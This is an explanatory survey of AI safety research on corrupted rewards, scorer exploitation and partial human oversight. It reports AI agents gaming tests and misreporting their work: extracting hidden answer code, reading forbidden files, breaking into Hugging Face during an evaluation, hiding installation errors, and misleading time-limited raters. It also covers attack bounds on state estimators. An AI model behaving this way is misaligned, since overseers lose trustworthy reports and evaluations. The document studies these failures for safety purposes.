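The term −KC, which normally corrects the estimate, is gone, so the error can shrink only if the system is stable by itself. In an unstable system, such as the chemical reaction, the error can grow without limit and never trigger the alarm.

In a stable system the error has a maximum, which depends on K. Suppose a room's state is its temperature, with A = 0.9 and C = 1. Disturbances change the temperature by up to 0.2 degrees per step, and the thermometer's noise is at most 0.5 degrees. The alarm threshold is the lowest that never causes a false alarm.

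| Correction strength K | Largest normal error | Alarm threshold | Largest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 degrees | 1.3 degrees | 7.2 degrees |
| 0.1 | 1.25 degrees | 1.75 degrees | 3.75 degrees |
| 0 | 2 degrees | 2.5 degrees | 2 degrees |

A smaller K gives the attacker less influence but makes the estimator less accurate when there is no attack. With K = 0, the estimator ignores the thermometer, so the attacker has no influence.

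The difference can be much larger in other systems. In one of Stafström and colleagues' Kalman filter examples, the error bound was 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. When they simulated a safety filter that allowed for an error of 1.22, the attack moved the system into an unsafe state by making the estimate look safe. A filter that allowed for 19.37 kept the system safe, but such a large margin can rule out many useful commands.

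They therefore propose choosing K to minimise a weighted combination of the two errors, with the designer setting the weight. Across 100 randomly generated stable systems, this brought the error bound under attack closer to the normal one than a Kalman filter did, but usually made the normal error larger. Designers can also lower the alarm threshold, which reduces the attacker's contribution to the bound proportionally. In further simulations, lowering the threshold by a quarter often didn't cause many more false alarms. These bounds apply only while the attacker stays below the threshold. An attacker willing to set off the alarm can cause a larger error, and the damage then depends on how quickly the operators respond.

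## Reward signals that do not match the true reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is its only information about what its designers want, so a false reward gives it the wrong goal. A faulty thermometer, by contrast, gives a thermostat the wrong temperature but leaves its target unchanged, because a householder sets the target separately.

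### A model of corrupted reward

In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a reinforcement learning agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and scored highly while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat as one case of the general problem of earning the true reward when the observed reward may be false.

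They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving to each next state for every state and action, and a reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for being in state s. To this they add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

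In an uncorrupted state, C(s, r) = r. The running example is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reads 1 there, so C(shower, r) = 1 for every r. Like the term e(t) in the sensor model, C does not specify how the error arose. The cause could be a software bug, a faulty sensor, a deceived supervisor, or an agent that has taken control of its own reward signal (wireheading). The agent always knows which state it is in, and only the reward can be false.

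A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything the agent has observed so far. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less total true reward it collects than the best policy would collect if it knew the true rewards from the start.

### Two worlds with the same observations

Suppose the robot acts for ten steps and observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If both rewards are accurate, it should spend all ten steps in the shower. But the true rewards could be the reverse, 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, so its regret is at least 5 in one of the two cases. Tossing a coin at each step to choose the room gives an average regret of 5 in both cases, and no learning method can guarantee less.

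The general proof pairs every world with its mirror image. Take any true reward R and corruption function C, and define

R′(s) = 1 − R(s) and C′(s, r) = C(s, 1 − r)

In the mirrored world every good state is bad and every bad state is good, but the new corruption function reverses the rewards again before the agent sees them. The observed reward is

C′(s, R′(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s))

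so the agent receives the same data in both worlds and acts in the same way. The two true rewards in each state add up to 1. If the agent collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it therefore collects t − G in the mirrored one.

Let M be the largest total that any policy could collect in the original world, and m the smallest. The largest total in the mirrored world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirrored one. The two regrets add to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. If we choose the original world to be the one where M − m is largest, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have in any world.

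Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and its proof is similar to the one for corrupted sensors. They admit that the result isn't surprising, because if the corruption can take any form, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem is useful because it makes designers state their assumptions about the corruption.

The observed reward can be far from the true one, as it is in all of the paper's examples. The boat, for instance, had a high score while its true reward was zero. As Fawzi and colleagues did for sensors, Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the number of corrupt states but not the size of the errors. They assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

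### An agent that allows for corruption

Everitt and colleagues define an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as the quantity to maximise. It starts with a probability for every combination of true rewards and corruption that its designers consider possible, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward. If the evidence suggested that the shower's reward was false, it would avoid the shower.

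"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even in an easy world where it can reach and stay in any state and many states have a high true reward. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of these rewards are corrupt. The agent visits every state, considers corruption unlikely, and settles in the one with an observed reward of 1.0. But the observed rewards would be the same if that state had a true reward of 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 had a true reward of 1.0. The agent would then collect 0.1 per step when it could collect 1.0.

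With n states, the worst-case loss per step is 1 − 1/n, the same as for an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward. Visiting the states again doesn't help, because each gives the same reading every time. Different starting probabilities might lead the agent to prefer the state that reads 0.7, but that choice is equally bad in another possible world.

This is a worst-case result. If the two corrupt states were chosen at random from the ten, the reading of 1.0 would be accurate four times out of five, and the agent's choice would usually be right.

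### Assessing a state from somewhere else

The agent fails because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no information from other states can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive a report on one state's reward while in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. With decoupled feedback, a corrupt state is one where the reports the agent receives may be false, whichever state they describe.

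Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the same report in both states, that state 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 has a reward of 1. An ordinary agent observes only the reported reward of its current state, which is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

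| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, if each reports only on itself | Corrupt states, if each reports on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Because at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the first, so it knows the true rewards.

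It succeeds here because the two reports agree. If state 2 had reported rewards of 1 and 0, the agent would have known that one of the states was corrupt but not which. To guarantee that an agent can always learn the true reward, Everitt and colleagues require every state to meet at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can assess it from a safe state.
- The agent can assess it from more than 2q states.

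The proof uses the fact that a report from a safe state is always correct. If more than 2q states report on the same reward, at most q of the reports are false, so more than q are correct. The correct reports agree with one another and form a majority.

The agent also has to visit enough states to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent moving at random will do so in a finite expected time, provided that it can always get from any state to any other. This theorem is useful for showing what can be learned, but its upper limit on the time is too loose to show how fast. For a grid of 25 squares with five possible actions, the limit is about 76 quadrillion steps, while a random walk would typically need only thousands.

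We can derive the threshold of 2q from the sensor theorem's threshold of 2s. Treat the list of true rewards as the unknown state of a system and each place where the agent receives reports as a sensor. The theorem then requires any two possible lists to differ on more than 2q sensors. Two lists are hardest to tell apart when they differ in the reward of a single state, because the difference shows only in the places that report on that state. So when no state is safe, more than 2q places must report on each state. The sensor proof also shows that if the corrupt places can report anything, 2q reports on a state are not enough to guarantee the right answer. A safe state corresponds to the protected thermometer that settled the five-thermometer problem.

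Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this test if even one state is corrupt. Each state's reward can be observed only from that one state, and 1 is greater than 2q only when q is zero. To pass the test, the designers would have to ensure that no state is corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that, under the two conditions, the agent that treats reward as evidence has an average regret per step that shrinks to zero over time. The same agent failed in the ten-state example, so it failed there because of a lack of data rather than a flaw in its reasoning.

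Evidence from human behavior can also fail to identify the true reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person act and infers the reward from their choices. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states in which the agent, whenever it is in state 2, sees the person trying to stay there. The person may prefer state 2, or they may prefer state 1 and the agent misperceives their actions in state 2. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's actions in state 1 don't indicate which state they prefer. If the agent considers misperception unlikely, it stays in state 2, and if the person actually prefers state 1, its regret is as large as possible. This construction is more elaborate than the one for an ordinary agent, so Everitt and colleagues think these agents may be less vulnerable.

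The positive result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. This assumption fits a sensor that fails in the shower. But if a supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is useful, reports from the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory all contain the same error, and taking a majority vote does not remove it. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions. Whether designers can collect decoupled feedback from people in practice is a separate question.

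### How optimisation finds scoring errors

The worst-case results can be relevant even when nobody is attacking the agent. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find states where the score is too high, because those states are among the highest scoring.

Suppose a system can produce 1,000 different outputs. The quality of 999 of them is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the scorer rates each of these exactly right. The other output is worthless, but the scorer gives it a score of 1. The system draws some outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

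| Outputs compared | Chance that the system keeps the worthless output | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the table, the average score keeps rising as the system compares more outputs. True quality rises at first, because comparing more outputs finds better ones, and then falls to zero. A system that compares 500 outputs does no better than one that picks at random, although its average score is more than twice as high. Quality falls because the system keeps the output with the highest score, and the scorer mistakenly gives its highest scores to bad outputs. The system is not trying to deceive the scorer and has no information about where the mistake is.

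Training an agent repeats this kind of selection many times. The algorithm tries variations in behaviour and strengthens those that earn more reward, so once the boat had happened to circle in the lagoon, training made circling more frequent. A thermostat doesn't search for errors in its thermometer, so an engineer can estimate how often the thermometer fails and accept the risk. But a scoring error that affects one output in a thousand can affect every output that a thorough search selects. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones that the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if errors fell at random. Optimisation can therefore select for errors, as an attacker would, which is a reason to take the worst case seriously.

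*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experimental studies that found the same pattern. Pan and colleagues (2022) found in four domains that stronger optimisation can raise the observed reward while performance on the intended task gets worse. Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised an AI system's outputs against a reward model, which predicts the ratings that people would give. When they optimised too hard, the outputs scored lower on a stronger model that served as the reference.

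### Choosing at random among high scores

The system that compared ten outputs had the highest true quality in the table, which suggests that a weaker search can be a remedy. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, weakens the search by having the agent set a threshold δ and choose at random among the options that score at least δ, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method in the easy worlds described above, where the agent can stay in any state. Let N be the number of states and K the number with an observed reward of at least δ. At most q of these K states are corrupt, and in the worst case their true reward is zero. The agent therefore chooses an accurate state with probability at least 1 − q/K, and its average true reward is at least

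δ(1 − q/K)

A high threshold guarantees a good reward in an accurate state, but it leaves fewer states to choose from, so a corrupt one is a likelier choice. To find the best compromise, Everitt and colleagues use their assumption that high rewards are common, which means that K is at least (1 − δ)N. The guarantee is then largest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the average true reward is at least

(1 − √(q/N))²

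With 10,000 states, of which 10 are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968. At least 316 states reach it, so the chance of choosing a corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the average true reward is at least 0.94. If 400 states are corrupt instead, the guaranteed average falls to 0.64.

Randomness helps here because the errors are in the states a maximising agent would choose. It would not help if the errors were scattered at random. The benefit also depends on whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose 99 of its 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state with almost the same observed reward. An agent that adds randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while an agent that chooses at random between the two states will reach the good one half the time.

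The researchers tested this in a simulated grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares with a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action. The ordinary version usually takes the best action it knows, and the softmax version chooses more randomly. Each result is an average over 100 runs of a million steps.

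| Goal squares | Ordinary Q-learning, observed reward | Ordinary Q-learning, true reward | Softmax, true reward | Quantilisation, true reward | Even choice among goal and corrupt squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Ordinary Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt square, however many goals there were. With two or four goals, quantilisation did about as well as expected from the simple calculation in the last column. With one goal it did worse, especially at the threshold of 0.8, where the true reward was only 0.05. All three thresholds lie between the empty squares' 0.1 and the goals' 0.9, so in principle they allow the same choices. The differences in their results probably came from how the program learned and carried out its choice,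 not from the rule.

The true reward varied widely between runs because the agent tended to settle either on a goal or on the corrupt square. With two goals and a threshold of 0.5, the average true reward was 0.62 and the standard deviation was 0.42. Quantilisation made settling on the corrupt square less likely, but a designer who runs such an agent once still takes a substantial risk.

Most real tasks don't let an agent stay in one rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues describe a general version of the method that chooses among policies that collect their reward in different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and they say it needs far too much data and computation for practical use. They speculate that the method would suit the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could give up a fifth of its score and choose among many ways of winning. If the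 false reward is far higher than any reward earned legitimately, the agent has to give up much more.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses another assumption, that false rewards differ sharply from the rewards of nearby states. In two small simulated worlds, a standard learner quickly learned to maximise the corrupted reward, with an average observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. A learner that detected the spikes achieved a true reward of 64, but needed about twice as much data as one with access to the true reward. A false reward that rises gradually across neighbouring states would be harder to detect this way.

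### Agents that exploit automatic scorers

The boat found the lagoon by trial and error. Current AI agents can find a flaw in a scorer much more directly, because they can read files, write programs and reason about how their work will be scored.

METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

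METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the estimated time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

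- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the estimate, and the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

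Phan and colleagues measured how often agents cheat in ten kinds of task that give them the opportunity. In one, the agent has to use only visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata leads to a file with the answer. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the metadata. Across nine current agents, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Explicit instructions to work honestly often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 concluded in its recorded reasoning that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, and its next command opened the file that contained them.

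A test by the security company Gray Swan found lower rates, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases. The two tests use different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found large differences between models, so frequent cheating is not an inevitable result of current training methods. A low rate is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Phan and colleagues point out, it shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the testers had planned.

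OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less on stealing answers.

This behaviour falls outside the corrupt-reward model, in which the agent's actions cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues list the case where the agent can change it as an open question. The majority vote works because at most q states are corrupt while the agent collects its reports. An agent that can alter its scorer can make an accurate state corrupt, so designers can no longer treat q as fixed when deciding how many reports are enough.

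## Human raters who see only part of what an AI system does

A human rater may know exactly what a good outcome is and still reward an AI system for a bad one, because the video, log or summary they see makes it look good. The yacht's captain was in the same position when he steered correctly according to a false display.

### The robot hand and the vault

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human ratings of videos of its attempts. Lang and Forré recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that the raters sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera, and gave this wrong behaviour a good rating. Training strengthens whatever earns good ratings, so the hand could learn to block the camera's view without any plan to deceive the raters.

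*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical, more capable AI that operates a vault holding a diamond. The owners judge its work through a camera. If they reward the AI whenever the diamond appears on the screen, it can succeed by protecting the diamond or by letting a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have information about the theft that the camera doesn't show, and the report is about how people could get the AI to reveal it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an unsolved problem.

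Raters often miss part of what happened even when nothing blocks the camera. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, the user can approve its answer without seeing the pages it used.

### Rating a belief about what happened

Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. Let s be everything that happened in one run of the system, and let G(s) be its total true reward. The rater sees an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have produced it. The run's observed reward is the average of the true rewards under that belief:

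G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

In practice, raters usually compare two runs instead of giving scores. The model assumes that they prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the first run's observed reward minus the second's, and β measures how consistently the rater chooses. If β is 1, a difference of 2 leads the rater to prefer the better-looking run 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, a learning system can work backwards from these percentages to the differences in observed reward. Standard RLHF treats them as differences in true reward, so it selects the policy with the highest average observed reward.

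Let J be a policy's average true reward and J_obs its average observed reward. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its runs, counting zero for any run they don't overestimate, and let E⁻ be the same average for underestimates. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It makes results look better than they are.
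- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the rater's underestimates, but at a cost that makes the outcome worse.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. A student who describes the work for the whole hour leaves the advisor better informed about the past week but gets no advice.

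Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest ratings. The selected policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals E⁺ − E⁻, so compared with the best policy, E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It doesn't assume that the AI system intends to deceive.

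### A failed installation that leaves no trace

One of the paper's examples shows how an agent can benefit from hiding a failure. The agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Success adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. We can set the penalty for a hidden failure at 6 points, because the user would rather know about it.

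Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. The total is 1 with no attempt and −5 with a hidden failure, so the rater gives a log with no such message the average, −2. The total is −4 with a visible failure, and the rater rates it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore raises its rating from −4 to −2 while lowering its true value from −4 to −5.

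| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true reward | Average observed reward, rater 50% sure of a hidden failure | Average observed reward, rater 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The agent should try the installation and report any errors. With the less suspicious rater, training selects the policy that hides errors, because its observed reward is 4.5. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 points on average. Training stops favouring it when the rater thinks the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on a simulated person's ratings and found that the agents' behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

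A suspicious rater can cause the other failure. Suppose only one installation attempt in ten succeeds, so the agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. If the agent stops, the rater sees no output from an installation. A rater who is 90% sure that this means a hidden failure values it at −4.4. Trying the installation openly has a reward of −2.5, both true and observed. Training therefore selects an attempt that usually fails, because the error message shows that the agent hid nothing.

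In another of the paper's examples, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library. The log records only errors by default, so an empty log can mean success. A successful installation is worth 5 points, and a visible failure loses 1. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which proves that an installation succeeded but makes the success worth 1 point less because the user doesn't want to read the log. If half of all attempts succeed, installing with the default log is worth 2 points on average, installing with the detailed log is worth 1.5, and not installing is worth 0.

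If the rater thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time, they value it at 0.5. The average observed reward is then −0.25 for the default installation and 1.5 for the detailed log, so training selects the detailed log. If the rater thinks silence means success 90% of the time, they value it at 4.5. The agent then gets the highest observed reward by not attempting the installation, since an attempt might produce a visible error.

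These failures depend on a mismatch between the rater's beliefs and the agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, the average observed reward would equal the average true reward. In the CUDA example, a rater who knew that the agent always tries the installation and hides errors would recognise every silent log as a failure and value it at −5, so the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so an accurate belief may become outdated.

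### Reward differences that feedback cannot reveal

Standard RLHF treats the rater as if they saw everything, and a learning system could do better if it knew what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues work out how much it could then infer. List the true rewards of all possible runs as G, and write the rater's beliefs as a matrix B with one row for each possible observation. The observed rewards are then BG. If some other list G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, then

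B(G + G′) = BG

so true rewards of G and G + G′ lead to the same ratings and the same comparisons. Lang and colleagues call the set of such lists the ambiguity, and include only those that could arise from rewards for individual states. Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to every run, but such a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the true total is 11 in both cases. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, totals of 15 with error messages suppressed and 7 without would also average 11 and produce the same ratings. A learning system could therefore learn the incorrect totals of 15 and 7. With a 50% chance of success, it would then assign an expected value of 5 to hiding errors and 1.5 to reporting them, so it would train the agent to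 hide them even if it had an exact model of the rater's beliefs.

The same algebra hides false data in a power grid. Adding G′ to the true rewards leaves the ratings unchanged, just as adding Hc to the meter readings leaves the residual unchanged. But the grid attacker has to alter meters, whereas this ambiguity exists even when everybody is honest and nothing is broken. That makes it more like the unobservable garage, whose temperature can't be worked out from any number of readings in the house. Collecting more ratings of the same logs doesn't help either. Showing the raters the agent's commands as well as the log would help, because the two kinds of success would then look different.

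The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only the silent log has two possible explanations, and the learning system can work out from other runs that one of them, stopping without an attempt, has a value of 0. If the system knows that the rater gives silent success a probability of 10% and values the silent log at 0.5, it can calculate that success is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

Lang and colleagues tested two examples, each in two settings, comparing standard RLHF with a version that used the simulated rater's true beliefs. The standard method never found the best policy, while the informed version found it in three of the four cases. The informed version failed in the CUDA example with the less suspicious rater, where the policy it learned still hid errors. They attribute its success with the more suspicious rater to luck, because the feedback still left the rewards ambiguous. They also prove that, when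 the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

### Modelling what raters notice

Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features the rater thinks are present, with a strength for each, because real people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. The rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by the value the rater gives that feature. If the learning system's model of the raters included their belief that the robot hand had grasped the ball, the system could credit their approval to grasping and not to what the hand actually did.

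Lang and Forré apply the idea to computer code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose valid code earns 4 points and a vulnerability subtracts 10. A rater who misses the vulnerability in a valid program gives the program 4 points, when its true value is −6. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the ratings carry no information about how much vulnerabilities matter. The ratings would be the same if a vulnerability added 10 points, so the learning system might reward vulnerable code.

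Rating one more program can solve this problem if that program is valid and has a vulnerability that the rater notices. The rater gives it −6, so the learning system can calculate that a vulnerability is worth −6 − 4 = −10 and mark down the program whose vulnerability the rater missed. In general, feedback determines the true reward if each possible outcome's true list of features is a weighted sum of the lists that the rater believed to be true. This resembles the rank test for observability, with rated examples in place of sensor readings.

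However, the calculation requires the learning system to identify which features each program really has and which ones the rater noticed. If it can't detect a vulnerability that the rater missed, having the value of vulnerabilities doesn't help. Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of true rewards and ratings that the exact model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal on real raters.

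### Raters with three to ten minutes

People can also miss part of an outcome because they run out of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for real people to recognise, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage but had far too little time to read it all.

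In the programming task, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then asked people to evaluate the original and trained models' outputs on 250 questions per task.

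| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of mistakes can't explain the rise. The raters did not become careless either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

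After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which, like an agent's log, show only part of what a program does. Some of these programs passed every test that a student wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the students' tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

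The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem.

### A disputed training setup

Later work has cast doubt on how this early result came about. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments and found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. In a rerun close to the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

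Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

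When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the difference in what the models learned. The change of model or prompting may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had deliberately limited what the reward models saw, because human raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper doesn't mention these limits, and that developers would normally treat them as serious bugs. The dispute matters because Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as ordinary RLHF.

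The flaw fits the theory of partial observation. A reward model that isn't given the passage can't check an answer against it, so training can reward a persuasive argument for either answer. Once the reward model was given the passage, right answers could earn a higher score. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when the scorer lacks crucial information than of how often ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

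They didn't repeat the human study, so their work doesn't change its measurements of how often people approved wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They also didn't retrain the programming model, whose original training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to check, but it is unknown how much of the rise in false approval would remain without them. Both teams trained models released in 2024 or earlier, so their results don't measure how often current systems mislead raters.

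## AI systems that change the judgement of their raters

A rater who missed a hidden failure can correct the rating after seeing the full log. But if the AI system has convinced the rater that such failures don't matter, the rater will look at the accurate log and sincerely give the wrong rating again.

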